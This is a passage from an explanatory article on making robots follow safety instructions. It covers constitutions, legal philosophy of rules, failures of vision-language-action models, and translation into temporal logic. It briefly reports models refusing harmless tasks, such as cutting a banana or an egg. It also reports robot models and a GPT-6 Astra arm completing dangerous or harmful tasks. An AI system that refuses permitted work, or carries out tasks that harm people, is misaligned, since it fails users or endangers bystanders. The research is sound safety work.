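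The images came with rules such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg" and a request to point to suitable objects. The models pointed to a forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of cases. The 20 kg rule is exact, but a model has to guess an object's weight from a picture. One failure came from misreading the request instead. The rule forbade touching anything hot from friction, and the model had to point to the items that met this constraint. It correctly identified a smoking rope as the hazard but then pointed to it, because it took the request to mean items that broke the rule. A robotics model had the lowest violation rate after extra training on 200 examples, in which it learned to list every object and mark each as allowed or forbidden.

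Newer models have since replaced all three general models. In July 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2, which plans a robot's steps and hands them to a VLA to carry out. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model outperforms its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. The model stopped a humanoid robot when someone came close and let it resume once the area was clear.

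*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, in which a model supervises a robot. It tests whether the model refuses tasks that break operating limits, stops the robot when hardware fails or a person is too close, keeps the VLA from attempting tasks it probably can't do, and asks people about unclear instructions (Google DeepMind, *Evals*). Supervising a robot is a more demanding test than answering questions about one, because a model that recognises harm may still cause it. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a trial in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controlled a physical arm and completed all five harmful tasks it was given.

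Google DeepMind's official model description, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), prohibits safety-critical uses, including uses in areas where "safety protocols are vital" and a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. It doesn't settle whether a kitchen with a child and a boiling kettle is such an area.

### Vehicles in the park

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this kind of uncertainty the *open texture* of rules. His example in *The Concept of Law* (1961) is a rule that no vehicle may be taken into a park. The rule clearly covers the cars, buses and motorcycles its author had in mind, but it is less clear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart didn't think better drafting could remove all such doubts. The rule's author cannot foresee every case, and so has never decided how much peace and quiet to give up for the children's enjoyment, which leaves someone else to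 decide when a child brings a toy car to the park.

Hart also imagined a world in which rules could settle everything in advance, because it had a limited number of features and people knew every way these could combine. He thought it obvious that ours is not such a world, but the software that builds a controller from a temporal formula does work with one. If its model of the kitchen contains only the propositions *on*, *in*, *boiling* and *near*, there are 16 possible combinations, and the designer can decide what to do about each one.

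*HomeGuard* (2026) gives reasons why hand-written rules of this sort work poorly in real homes, including unreliable scene descriptions and the number of ways objects can interact. Fifty objects form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. Most pairs are harmless, but someone would have to find the dangerous ones, such as a blanket and a space heater.

A formula doesn't remove open texture either, because the labelling function still has to classify water at 95 °C as *boiling* or not.

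There is some evidence that written rules carry over to cases their authors never saw. The rules in the generated constitutions came only from the edited pictures, yet six of them raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's alignment on the hospital-report questions from 89.7% to 94.7%. Part of that coverage must come from the model itself, given how well it did with "Do no harm".

Sentences also make it easy to take account of context. Using a chainsaw on a table leg may be right for a construction robot that is demolishing a wooden structure, and it is wrong for a robot butler clearing the dining table. Once someone has noticed the difference, a designer can write

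$$\Box(\mathit{sawing} \rightarrow \mathit{demolition}),$$

which allows sawing only during demolition. But the robot then needs a way to tell what job it is doing, and the designer needs another exception for a butler that has to free someone trapped under the table. A language model can often work out both from a sentence of context.

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller, replying in 1958 to an earlier version of Hart's example, objected that even the clear cases depend on a rule's purpose. A Second World War military truck is certainly a vehicle, but Fuller asked whether the rule would apply if local people wanted to mount one on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The robot surgeon raises the same problem, since a scalpel cut is plainly an injury. Ignoring a rule's purpose can produce silly results. In another live trial by Sermanet and colleagues, the model objected to cutting a banana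 because of a rule about fragile items.

### What nobody says about cleaning the kitchen

A person who asks a robot to clean the kitchen expects it not to mix bleach and ammonia, which together give off toxic gas. Sinha and colleagues use this as an example of an unspoken expectation.

In "Logic and Conversation", a 1967 lecture published in 1975, the philosopher Paul Grice explained how people convey things without saying them. Listeners assume that a speaker is cooperating by being truthful, relevant and clear, and by giving enough information but not too much. In one of his examples, someone standing by a car says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by tells him there is a garage round the corner. She conveys that the garage is open without saying so, because her answer would be irrelevant if she thought it was closed. Grice called what she conveys an *implicature*. Similarly, "The baby's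 asleep", said to a robot that is about to vacuum, conveys that it shouldn't start.

Grice's broader idea of cooperation explains the bleach example better than implicature does. An implicature is something the speaker means the listener to work out, and the person who wants a clean kitchen may not know that the mixture is dangerous. Grice thought that similar expectations apply when people work together without speaking. If you are helping me bake a cake and I need sugar, I don't expect you to hand me salt, and if I need a spoon, I don't expect a trick spoon made of rubber. A helper can infer these things from the purpose of the task. In the same way, a helper can infer that filling the kitchen with toxic gas would defeat the purpose of cleaning it, even if nobody mentioned gas.

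A speaker can also cancel an implicature. "The baby's asleep, but carry on" is not a contradiction, and it allows the robot to vacuum after all. Formulas behave differently. If $T_1$ is the set of trajectories that satisfy one formula and $T_2$ the set that satisfy another, a robot that has to obey both is limited to

$$T_1 \cap T_2 \subseteq T_1.$$

Adding a formula to a specification can rule out trajectories but never readmit any, so a designer who wants an exception has to rewrite the original formula. Some logics allow new information to override an earlier conclusion, but someone has to write the default assumptions into them. In ordinary language, people can make an exception by adding another sentence.

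### Different readers and no margin

The same words can affect two models differently. On the questions from hospital reports, Asimov's Three Laws lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's alignment from 89.7% to 87.6% but raised GPT-4 Turbo's from 90.6% to 92.0%. This is weak evidence, because these questions have 163 human labels and each change amounts to a few answers. The model used in the live trials refused to approve cutting an egg, on the grounds that an egg is a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues don't count that as an error, because people disagree about it too.

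A rule written as a sentence also doesn't measure how close the robot is to breaking it. The live check did produce a "violation score", 0% for the banana and 92% for the hand, but this measures the model's confidence, since it comes from the probabilities the model assigns to the answers "true" and "false". Unlike the margin $h$ in the kettle rule, the score isn't a distance, so a safety filter could not calculate a safe speed from it. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) accordingly describes a layered approach that combines reasoning about meaning with separate collision-avoidance systems.

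After an accident, even an accurate recording may not settle whether the robot kept the kettle "away from the child". In law, courts decide such questions, and Hart thought that a judge has to choose in unclear cases because the rule doesn't contain the answer. A robot's model resolves unclear cases by itself while the robot is working, and the household may not notice that the instruction left a choice open.

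Human labels don't remove the problem, because people disagree too. Jindal and colleagues had five people rate each written situation and video in ASIMOV-2.0, then dropped the items with too little agreement. For videos, they set the threshold at 60%, or three raters out of five. They also dropped videos if the raters differed too much about the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury. These filters make the scoring fairer, since answers can't be marked right or wrong on an item without an agreed answer. But they also leave mostly clear cases in the test and remove borderline ones. A score of 92% on the remaining items may therefore be weak evidence of performance on cases where interpreting a sentence takes the most judgment.

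### Rules that people can read and amend

Sermanet and colleagues accept that no constitution is perfect and that a model needs common sense to apply one. They argue that written rules are useful even when a model has enough common sense to write them itself, because models differ in what they know and a shared text gives all of them the same standard. The small, fast models that suit robots may lack safety knowledge that larger ones have. People can also read a constitution and change it. Sermanet and colleagues think robots would need common written principles even if these did not improve alignment scores.

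One generated rule was "I should avoid touching door handles without adult supervision." This would make a home robot nearly useless, but a hospital might want a person present whenever the robot goes through a door. The household or the hospital can edit the list of rules without an engineer, while formulas can be changed only by someone who can read them.

This argument works best for short constitutions. One of the generated constitutions has 18 rules, which a family could discuss over dinner, but nobody is likely to go through 50,000 words. Amending the rules repeatedly also tends to make them wordier and more alike, so it becomes harder to see what each one adds.

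The effects of a rule can be hard to predict even when the rule is short and easy to read. Deleting the rule about door handles has an obvious effect, but an amendment about minimising harm could change the robot's answer in any situation where someone might get hurt. The household would have to test the new wording to find out which answers had changed. After one round of amendment, Asimov's Three Laws were still only three rules and 650 characters long, but their average alignment had fallen from 75.1% to 69.7%.

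## Why robots that accept instructions may not act on them

In tests of robot constitutions, a model read a rule and answered a question about it. A robot carrying a kettle has to turn the rule into movement. A vision-language-action model (VLA) accepts any sentence as input, but the sentence may not affect what the arm does, or may affect it in the wrong way. Several groups measured these failures in 2026 and found them common.

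### From a word to a result

A dictionary defines "kettle" with words such as "vessel", "spout" and "boil", and defines those with more words. Someone who knew only the dictionary could recite the definition and still be unable to find the kettle on a stove. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this the *symbol grounding problem* in 1990. *A Survey of Robotic Language Grounding* (Cohen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) summarises it as the problem of mapping symbols, or the words in an utterance, to what a body senses and does in the physical world. For a robot, this means connecting the words of a command to its own behaviour.

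The survey, co-written by the roboticist Stefanie Tellex, places the solutions on a spectrum. At one end, software translates "avoid the red room" into a short temporal formula, and engineers supply a detector for the red room and controllers for the motors. At the other end, a neural network turns the words and the camera image into long lists of numbers, called *embeddings*, and turns those directly into movement. Engineers don't have to define "red room" in advance, so the robot can in principle handle more of what people say. But the network needs far more training data, and its behaviour is harder to explain or guarantee.

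Suppose someone tells the robot to take the kettle to the table and keep it away from the child. Three links have to hold:

- **Word to object.** "Kettle" and "child" must pick out the right things in the camera image.
- **Sentence to movement.** The instruction as a whole must change the path of the arm, so that "keep it away" makes the path bend.
- **Movement to consequence.** The movement must have the result the speaker wanted. A robot that gives the child a wide berth and then leaves the kettle at the edge of the table has failed here.

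If the robot uses formulas, engineers can inspect the labelling function, the planner and the model of the kitchen separately. SENTINEL's comparison of plans with executed movements relied on this kind of separation. A VLA does everything in one network, so researchers can't tell from a wrong movement which link failed and have to find out by experiment.

### Doing the task without the instruction

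In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language-action (VLA) model on camera images with the instructions hidden. It succeeded 44.6% of the time on 24 simulated household tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model trained with the instructions.

They blame the way people collect robot data. An operator usually repeats one task many times in one scene, so if a cabinet is in view, the instruction is almost always "open the cabinet". The picture gives the instruction away. Information theory turns this into a limit,

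$$I(L; A \mid V) \le H(L \mid V),$$

where $V$ is the image, $L$ the instruction and $A$ the action. The right-hand side measures how uncertain the instruction still is once you have seen the image. The left-hand side measures how much of that uncertainty disappears when you also see the action, which can't be more than there was. If every scene comes with a single instruction, the right-hand side is zero, and the data contain nothing for a model to learn from the words. Two equally common instructions per scene allow up to 1 bit. If one of the two accounts for 95% of the demonstrations, the limit drops to 0.29 bits.

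Results on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks, fit this account. The table gives success rates from Lian and colleagues.

| LIBERO tasks | Trained with instructions | Trained without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In the Goal set, ten tasks share one scene. A model without instructions has no information about which one to do, and 9.8% is about what it would score by picking one at random.

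A model trained with instructions might depend on them even if it could have managed without them. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this by removing the instructions from three VLAs after training. Average success on LIBERO fell from 97.1% to 69.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, from 96.9% to 51.7% for $\pi_{0.5}$ and from 94.2% to 18.5% for its predecessor $\pi_0$. So the models rely on language to very different degrees, and their scores on the normal test are too similar to show this.

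### New instructions in familiar scenes

Giving a robot an instruction that conflicts with the habits it learned in training is a harder test than giving it no instruction. Fang and colleagues built the LIBERO-CF benchmark, which pairs familiar scenes with instructions for a different but feasible task, often one involving an object that was only in the background during training. They recorded how often the gripper touched the named object, how often the robot completed the new task, and how often it did the old task instead.

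Across 50 such tasks, $\pi_{0.5}$ completed the new task in 13.2% of trials and the old one in 60.9%. For OpenVLA-OFT, the figures were 0.4% and 78.6%. The robots were competent, but they often did the old task when asked to do the new one. In one set of scenes, removing the old task's object doubled the three models' average success rate on the new task, from 20% to 40%.

Fang and colleagues call this a *vision shortcut*: the scene alone triggers a familiar routine. Their remedy amplifies whatever effect the instruction has. The software calculates one action with the instruction and one without, then uses

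$$a = a_{\text{without}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}}).$$

Suppose the image alone would send the hand 10 cm to the left, and the instruction reduces this to 6 cm. With $\omega = 1$, the hand still moves 6 cm. With $\omega = 1.5$, the value chosen for $\pi_{0.5}$, it moves only 4 cm. The better version of this method raised the model's success on new tasks to 21.7% and cut its performance of old tasks to 36.2%.

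A few extra demonstrations helped more. On a real robot arm, the researchers trained $\pi_{0.5}$ on 20 demonstrations of each familiar task and either zero, one or two demonstrations of each of four alternative tasks. On the alternatives, it succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with no demonstrations of them, 8 of 40 with one of each, and 22 of 40 with two of each. Using the amplified instruction as well as two demonstrations raised this to 30 of 40.

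Sometimes an instruction strongly affects what a robot does but leads to the wrong action. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a test in which the instruction identified one of two objects by position ("top" or "bottom") or by colour ("red" or "blue"). The colours and positions were combined in ways the models had not seen in training. GR00T-N1.6, a model for humanoid robots, picked the correct object 100% of the time when the instruction gave a position and 5% when it gave a colour. Guessing would give 50%, so the colour words must have affected the arm's movement. In training, "red" had always gone with a downward movement, and the arm still went down when the red object was at the top.

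The paper calls this a *lexical-kinematic shortcut*, in which the model links a word directly to a movement without using the image. Another model, Being-H0.5, mostly reached for the upper object whatever the instruction, and $\pi_{0.5}$ often stopped early, possibly because the word and the image had opposing effects on its movement. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) reports a related pattern in which altered instructions made a model perform another behaviour from its training instead of the one requested.

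### Finding the object and reaching elsewhere

In these tests, a robot that goes to the wrong place may have failed to find the object, or it may have found it and gone somewhere else. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) separated these two failures in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*. They swapped the requested object with another and left the instruction unchanged. Five of six VLAs almost always closed the gripper where the object had been during training, and the sixth, $\pi_{0.5}$, usually did.

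They then examined *attention*, the weights that determine how much a network draws on one part of its input when it processes another. After they moved a wine bottle, the share of $\pi_{0.5}$'s attention from the bottle's name to its new place in the image rose from 0% to 30%. The model had linked the word to the object, but the arm still mostly went to the old place.

In $\pi_{0.5}$, the instruction can influence the action directly or through the model's representation of the image. Over 200 trials with moved objects, the unmodified model reached the right object 29 times. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. The direct route was therefore steering the arm toward where the objects had been in training. When the objects were in those original positions, the model reached them in 199 of 200 trials even without the direct route,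 so an ordinary test would not have revealed the conflict. The researchers then strengthened the image route and suppressed the direct one without retraining the model, which raised success on a larger set of moved objects from 16.6% to 40.8%.

Some models do not even find the object. In $\pi_0$, attention did not follow the bottle, and neither intervention helped. *RoboFollow* (2026) likewise found that the part of the model that handles images and language often misunderstood the scene, and that even when it understood, the robot often did not move accordingly. The distinction matters for the rule about the kettle because a child has no usual place in the kitchen. An arm that has learned to associate "child" with a particular spot will avoid the wrong part of the room.

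### Instructions about how to move

Most of these experiments vary which object the robot should pick up, but safety rules often concern how it should move, such as which side to approach from or which part of an object to hold. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied instructions of this kind in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*. They recorded failed attempts at simulated pick-and-place tasks, used another model to write a correction based on each video, and ran the task again from the same starting point.

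The content of a correction made almost no difference to how often three general-purpose vision-language-action models recovered from failures. They recovered 12.8% of their failures with the correction and 11.8% with a reversed correction that said, for example, "left" instead of "right". Simply trying again with a different random seed recovered 28.2%. Comparing the corrections with this retry is a little unfair to them, because they kept the seed of the failed attempt, but the comparison between correct and reversed corrections is fair because both kept it.

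Park and colleagues suspected that the problem came from the training data, in which one sentence usually covers an entire demonstration, from reaching for the object to letting go of it. They generated about 270,000 sentences describing the separate stages, such as moving left or closing the gripper, and trained five models on the same movements with this more detailed text. These models moved the arm in the direction given by the correction in about 84% of trials, compared with about 53% for the original models and 50% by chance.

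The retrained models improved only on the kinds of wording found in the new text, which very often described directions of movement but rarely mentioned approach sides or parts of objects. In another task, a transparent barrier blocked one side of a carrot, and the robot could learn which side was open only from the instruction. Every time a robot completed the task, its gripper had passed over the barrier. This was an extreme test, because the barrier was completely invisible to the cameras, but a designer could have written the same rule as a forbidden region in a line or two. The retrained models did no better than chance when the instruction specified which end of the carrot to grasp or which half of a towel to put a spoon on.

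### "Not"

Many of the rules a household would give a robot are prohibitions. Demonstrations teach these badly, because each recording shows a robot doing something and is labeled with what it did. The instruction "do not put the bowl on the stove" also contains all the important words of "put the bowl on the stove," so a robot could confuse the two.

Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, tested that prohibition and others like it on OpenVLA, an open-source VLA released in 2024. They used the LIBERO scene with ten possible tasks. If $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of those ten tasks plus "do none of them", then an instruction not to do task $f$ allows

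$$A = \mathcal{G} \setminus \{f\}.$$

When told not to do a task, the robot could have obeyed by doing any of the other nine or by staying still. It did the forbidden task in 95 of 120 trials (79%) and stalled without completing any task in the other 25. When given commands without "not", it completed 78% of tasks, and its failures were also stalls. The word "not" therefore had no detectable effect on which task the robot did.

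The model encoded the word "not". A simple classifier could detect whether the instruction contained it with perfect accuracy from the model's internal activity in an early layer, and with 76% accuracy from a late layer. But a second classifier, which identified the task the model was about to perform, gave similar answers for "X" and "not X". When Srivastava and Aqlan altered the early representation of the instruction to resemble that of a different task, the robot switched to that task in 12 of 18 trials. The names of tasks and objects therefore controlled the arm, whether or not the instruction contained "not".

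This small study tested one older model in one simulated scene, and none of the ten instructions used in the model's final training contained a negation. Every prohibition ruled out a whole task, so the study doesn't test a rule such as "don't tilt the bowl". Srivastava and Aqlan advise enforcing prohibitions outside the instruction.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Tell Robot What Not to Do*, report that targeted training greatly improved a robot-control model's ability to follow negated instructions. Their benchmark, NegaBench, has ten scenarios with instructions such as "place any food except the chips on the plate". A trial counts as a success only if the robot completes the task and respects the exclusion. Before the training, the model, $\pi_{0.5}$, succeeded on 92.77% of ordinary instructions but only 2.60% of negated ones. Afterward, it succeeded on 92.51% of ordinary instructions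 and 88.45% of negated ones. On a real robot arm, success with five negated household instructions rose from 31 to 222 of 250 trials.

Their method builds on a finding about how instructions affect the robot's actions. When they blocked the action-generating part of $\pi_{0.5}$ from reading the text in its deeper layers, the robot still distinguished between instructions. It no longer did when they blocked the image representation from drawing on the text. (The moved-object experiments found a harmful direct route in the same model, but that route mattered little while objects stayed in their usual places.) So the researchers tried to correct the image representation. They paired negated sentences by hand with positive sentences that satisfy them, such as "place the fries on the plate", and trained small added layers until both sentences in a pair produced nearly the same internal representation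 of the relevant parts of the image. A learned switch turns the correction off for ordinary commands.

The original network stayed frozen. Training required no recordings of negated tasks and took 4.6 hours, compared with 180 hours for a version that learned from such recordings and scored almost the same (88.60%). The robot still handed over the knife in 21 of 25 trials when asked for it directly, so it had not simply learned to avoid certain objects.

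However, the 13 negated sentences used in training were also the negated instructions in the benchmark. Li and colleagues say they aimed to adapt a robot to a given set of negated instructions, and they report no test on any others. The model may have learned what "except" does, or it may have learned 13 new names for tasks it could already do. One training pair matches "pick up the drink that is not red" with "pick up the drink that is green". If someone put a blue drink next to a red one, a robot that had learned only this pairing would look for a green drink and find none.

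### Why a clumsy robot can look safe

A robot can follow an instruction perfectly and still cause harm if the instruction is dangerous. This is a failure of the link from movement to consequence, and it is easy to measure wrongly. Suppose two robots each receive 100 dangerous requests. Robot A attempts them all but is so clumsy that it completes only 5, while robot B refuses 90 and completes 9 of the other 10. A test that counts completed harms would rate A as safer, even though it refused nothing.

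In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) avoid this by pairing every dangerous task with harmless ones that need the same movement. For example, the robot inserts an object into an ordinary slot or an electrical socket, or puts a power bank on a tray or a stove. If it can do the harmless version, lack of skill alone can't explain a failure to do the dangerous one. They also record how far the robot gets. It *attempts* a task when its hand comes within 10 cm of the relevant object, and it *commits* when it reaches a position where the harm is about to happen.

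As four vision-language-action models (VLAs) trained only on harmless tasks got better at those tasks, they also completed more of the dangerous ones. By the end of training, $\pi_0$ completed 36% of the harmless tasks and 33% of the dangerous ones in simulation, and it reached the point of commitment in 61% of the dangerous trials. On the socket task, the model NORA would seem marginally safer than VLA-Adapter if judged by completed harm alone (34% against 36%), but it committed to the harm far more often (62% against 46%).

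Chen and colleagues tested $\pi_0$ on a real arm, using a soft mannequin in place of a baby. The robot completed 89% of the harmless handovers and 82% of the dangerous ones. They think it carried out so many dangerous handovers because training rewards a model for reproducing movements and never for declining to make one. General vision-language models can recognize many of these hazards. One that they used as an external judge caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard but missed every case of property damage.

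They then added recordings in which a robot receives a dangerous instruction, starts to approach and returns to its resting position. On the real arm, the average rate of completed harm fell from 39.6% to 0.4%, and success on harmless tasks stayed about the same. In simulation, most remaining failures were in pairs that look alike, such as handing different objects to a baby. Chen and colleagues therefore suspect the robots had partly learned to recognise surface features of dangerous instructions instead of the danger.

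### A poor medium, or missing examples?

These failures may occur because ordinary language is poorly suited to expressing hard limits on movement, or because the training data has gaps that researchers are now closing.

Much evidence supports the second reading. Two demonstrations per task, richer descriptions of the same recordings, and examples of refusal each produced large gains without a new kind of robot or model. The inequality in LangForce explains why such changes should work, because it shows that a model can learn to use an instruction only if the same scene sometimes calls for different actions. Others now build data on that principle. *InstructMove* (2026) uses scenes with at least two plausible goals, only one of which matches the instruction. For driving, *Language2Drive* (2026) cites SimLingo, a system whose training data pair the same traffic scene with alternative instructions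 and matching actions.

The NegaBench result partly supports this reading. A few hours of training on a tiny fraction of the network's parameters changed the outcome, so the original 2.60% did not reflect a lack of skill or a permanent inability to act on such sentences. The result doesn't show that the gap has closed for negation in general, which would require a test on prohibitions absent from the training set. The carrot experiments, in which learned directions did not transfer to unfamiliar wording, give some reason to expect a lower score on such a test.

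The benchmark is weak evidence for or against the first reading. Nearly all of its exclusions still give the robot something to do, such as fetching the spoon and not the knife, and none limits speed, force or distance. Even so, a success rate of 88.45% means that about one trial in nine fails. Some of those failures may be dropped objects rather than broken rules, but a household could not rely on that rate to enforce a hard limit around boiling water. More data would probably raise the rate, but a higher rate would still not guarantee that every action satisfies the rule.

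*ManipScope* (Li, Li and colleagues, November 2026) replayed identical simulated scenes while changing which object the instruction specified. A robot passed only if it went for the right object under every instruction. With two objects, a robot choosing at random would pass a quarter of the time, and one that always went for the same object would never pass. Averaged over all the scenes, random choice would pass 16% of the time. Ten recent VLAs passed only 3.9% of the time, although nearly all of them could carry out the movements involved. But an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-6, which controlled the robot by calling software tools, passed 88% of the time.

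The strongest general models can therefore follow instructions that the specialised robot models ignore. This does not make them safe, since GPT-6 Astra completed all five harmful tasks in the earlier trial with a physical arm. These agents are also slow. GPT-6.2 Astra, the fastest tested, took about 12 seconds per decision, long enough for a person walking at the industrial standard's speed of 1.6 m/s to cover nearly 20 metres.

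One compromise is to let the agent choose the object and a fast VLA move the arm. In three scenes where one VLA alone had never passed, this combination passed in 7, 6 and 3 of 10 trials. It suits a request for any piece of tableware except the knife, because the agent can simply ask the VLA for the spoon. "Keep the kettle a metre away from the child" is harder to turn into a simple request for the VLA, because it doesn't name a target and it applies throughout the arm's movement.

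## Translating instructions into formulas and checking the result

A household can't rely on a vision-language-action model (VLA) to follow the instruction "keep the kettle away from the child". Software could instead translate the instruction into a temporal formula and build a controller that is guaranteed to satisfy that formula, at least in the software's model of the kitchen. The guarantee doesn't cover the translation, so if the formula is wrong, the robot will reliably follow the wrong rule.

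### From a sentence to a formula

Suppose someone tells the robot, "Take the kettle to the table and never enter the play corner." *GinSign* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) divides the translation of this instruction into lifting, translation proper and grounding.

*Lifting* finds the phrases that describe something the robot can do or observe and replaces them with placeholders. Here it leaves "$p_1$ and never $p_2$", where $p_1$ stands for taking the kettle to the table and $p_2$ for being in the play corner. The translation step then chooses the operators:

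$$\Diamond p_1 \wedge \Box \neg p_2.$$

*Grounding* ties each placeholder to an atomic proposition in the robot's own vocabulary, which English and colleagues call its *signature*. A signature lists types (object, place), constants of each type (kettle, teapot, table, play corner) and predicates that combine them. The predicate *deliver* takes an object and a place, so "deliver the table to the kettle" is not a possible proposition. The finished formula is

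$$\Diamond\, \mathit{deliver}(\mathit{kettle}, \mathit{table}) \wedge \Box\, \neg\, \mathit{at}(\mathit{playCorner}).$$

People don't always use the words in the signature. In one of the paper's examples, the speaker asks for a "bookbag" to go to "shipping", and the software has to match these to the constants *backpack* and *loading_dock*. This kind of grounding only links words to symbols, so the labelling function still has to find the kettle and the play corner in the camera image.

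To score a translator, researchers compare its formula with a reference formula that has the intended meaning. Comparing the text isn't enough, because $\Box\neg p_2$ and $\neg\Diamond p_2$ look different and mean the same. Two formulas $\varphi$ and $\psi$ are *equivalent* if exactly the same traces satisfy both. Software tests this by searching for a trace that satisfies

$$\varphi \wedge \neg\psi \quad \text{or} \quad \psi \wedge \neg\varphi,$$

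using the automata that also serve to build controllers. If it finds no such trace, the formulas are equivalent. Suppose the translator had produced $\neg p_2\ \mathcal{U}\ p_1$, "stay out of the play corner until the kettle is on the table". The search would find a robot that delivers the kettle and then rolls through the play corner, which satisfies this formula but not the reference.

### Four ways to produce the formula

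The simplest method is to ask a general language model for the formula. The model writes it one token at a time and can choose any of tens of thousands of tokens at each step. It can make mistakes even during lifting. In *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (2025), English, Simon and colleagues asked GPT-4o to copy a sentence with placeholders in it. The model tidied up the wording and dropped "eventually", which the next stage needed to choose the right operator.

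Their own system, GraFT, doesn't rewrite the sentence. A smaller model labels each word with a number, either 0 or the number of the proposition it belongs to, so "the asset" and a later "it" can share a label. A second model then writes the formula under grammatical constraints. At each step, the software works out the set $V$ of tokens that the grammar permits, which has between 1 and 20 members. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest, as Yüksel and Aksaray's filter does with a robot's actions:

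$$p'(v) = \frac{p(v)}{\sum_{u \in V} p(u)} \quad \text{for } v \in V.$$

If the formula so far is $\Box$ ("always"), GraFT rules out $\wedge$ ("and") as the next symbol, because the grammar doesn't allow "always and", but it still allows $\neg$ ("not") and $\Diamond$ ("eventually"). GraFT applies the same restriction during training, so the model doesn't have to learn the grammar from examples. On three benchmarks, GraFT was on average 5.49% more accurate than earlier systems, and 14.06% more accurate on kinds of text it had not trained on.

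The grammar allows either $\neg$ or $\Diamond$ after $\Box$, so $\Box\neg\mathit{table}$ ("never go to the table") and $\Box\Diamond\mathit{table}$ ("keep going back to the table") are both well formed.

GinSign addresses a different source of error, the vocabulary. It first picks a predicate, then fills in each argument from the constants of the right type. With 5 predicates, 50 objects and 20 places, GinSign chooses a *deliver* proposition by selecting from 5 options, then 50, then 20, while a system that chose the complete proposition in one step would have to consider 1,000 combinations for that predicate alone.

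The benefit shows up only in a test that includes grounding. On a set of warehouse instructions, both GinSign and an older system, Lang2LTL, got the logical structure right every time. When the propositions also had to be right, Lang2LTL's score fell to 38.8%, while GinSign's was 95.0%. But GinSign can't yet ground numbers or time limits, so it can't translate "within a metre" or "within ten minutes".

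In November 2026 a group at ETH Zürich did away with text generation altogether. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, use a classifier that answers fixed questions about the instruction. For "Visit street 5 while ensuring you never enter parking lot 2", four questions are enough: whether there is a place to visit, which one, whether there is a place to avoid, and which one. A simple program then inserts the answers into templates and joins the results with "and":

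$$\Diamond\,\mathit{street5} \wedge \Box\,\neg\,\mathit{parkingLot2}.$$

The classifier answers all the questions in one pass. It has 421 million parameters, small enough to run on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, in about a second per instruction. A robot that has to work without an internet connection can therefore use it.

A list of questions covers only the patterns its designer thought of. For nested instructions, Schön and colleagues built a second version that constructs the formula from the outside in. One example is the rule that whenever the robot visits street 5, it must avoid parking lot 2 until it reaches house 4. The translator first chooses $\Box$, then the arrow, then *street5* and $\mathcal{U}$, and so on until the formula has no gaps. A wrong choice at one level carries over to the levels below.

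The translators were tested on instructions for a mobile robot's errands, on sentences whose formulas had structures absent from the training data, and on commands for a mine rover. The table shows how often each translator's output was equivalent to the reference formula.

| Translator | Robot errands | New formula shapes | Mine rover |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETH classifier | 80.0% | 66.3% | 95.4% |
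| Best small language model trained on the same task | 80.1% | 52.2% | 83.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.5% | 73.3% | 96.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0% | 74.0% | 97.2% |

The large models in the cloud are still the most accurate, but they mistranslated about one errand in ten. The high scores for the mine rover partly reflect the test's design. Each command combined up to three patterns from the researchers' list, and a language model rather than a miner worded it.

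For the errands, the question list could express 674 of the 678 reference formulas, so nearly all the classifier's errors came from wrong answers. One of the four exceptions was $\Box\neg(\mathit{house4} \wedge \mathit{bottle2})$, which forbids two things together but allows each separately. The kettle rule $\Box\neg(\mathit{boiling} \wedge \mathit{near})$ has the same form, so the classifier could not produce it with this list even if it answered every question correctly.

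### Well formed and wrong

If the ETH classifier finds no pattern in an instruction, the software outputs the formula "true". Schön and colleagues call this an arbitrary choice that keeps every output grammatical, and none of their test instructions actually means "true". Every trajectory satisfies this formula, so a safety rule translated this way would have no effect, and a grammar check would not catch the error.

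The translator in *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) automatically rejects formulas that do not parse, that no trace satisfies, or that are trivially true. In the tests, 72.2% of its outputs were not equivalent to the reference. Of these wrong formulas, 8.7% failed to parse, 12.3% were impossible to satisfy and 7.4% were trivially true. The other 71.6% passed every check.

Many of these errors involved the scope of an operator, such as writing $(p\ \mathcal{U}\ q) \rightarrow r$ instead of $p\ \mathcal{U}\ (q \rightarrow r)$. Suppose that $p$ holds now, $q$ holds only at the next step and $r$ never holds. The first formula is false because $p\ \mathcal{U}\ q$ is true and $r$ is false. The second is true because $q$ is false now, so $q \rightarrow r$ already holds.

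*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) counted the errors in formulas that language models wrote for engineering requirements. The most common error, with 32 cases, was leaving out part of the requirement. In 29 cases the model formulated a proposition wrongly, and in 23 the formula could be true even though the system had broken the requirement. Only two were syntax errors. Omissions are particularly hard to notice in a safety rule because the shorter formula is easier to satisfy, so the software will find a controller for it without difficulty.

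### One sentence, two formulas

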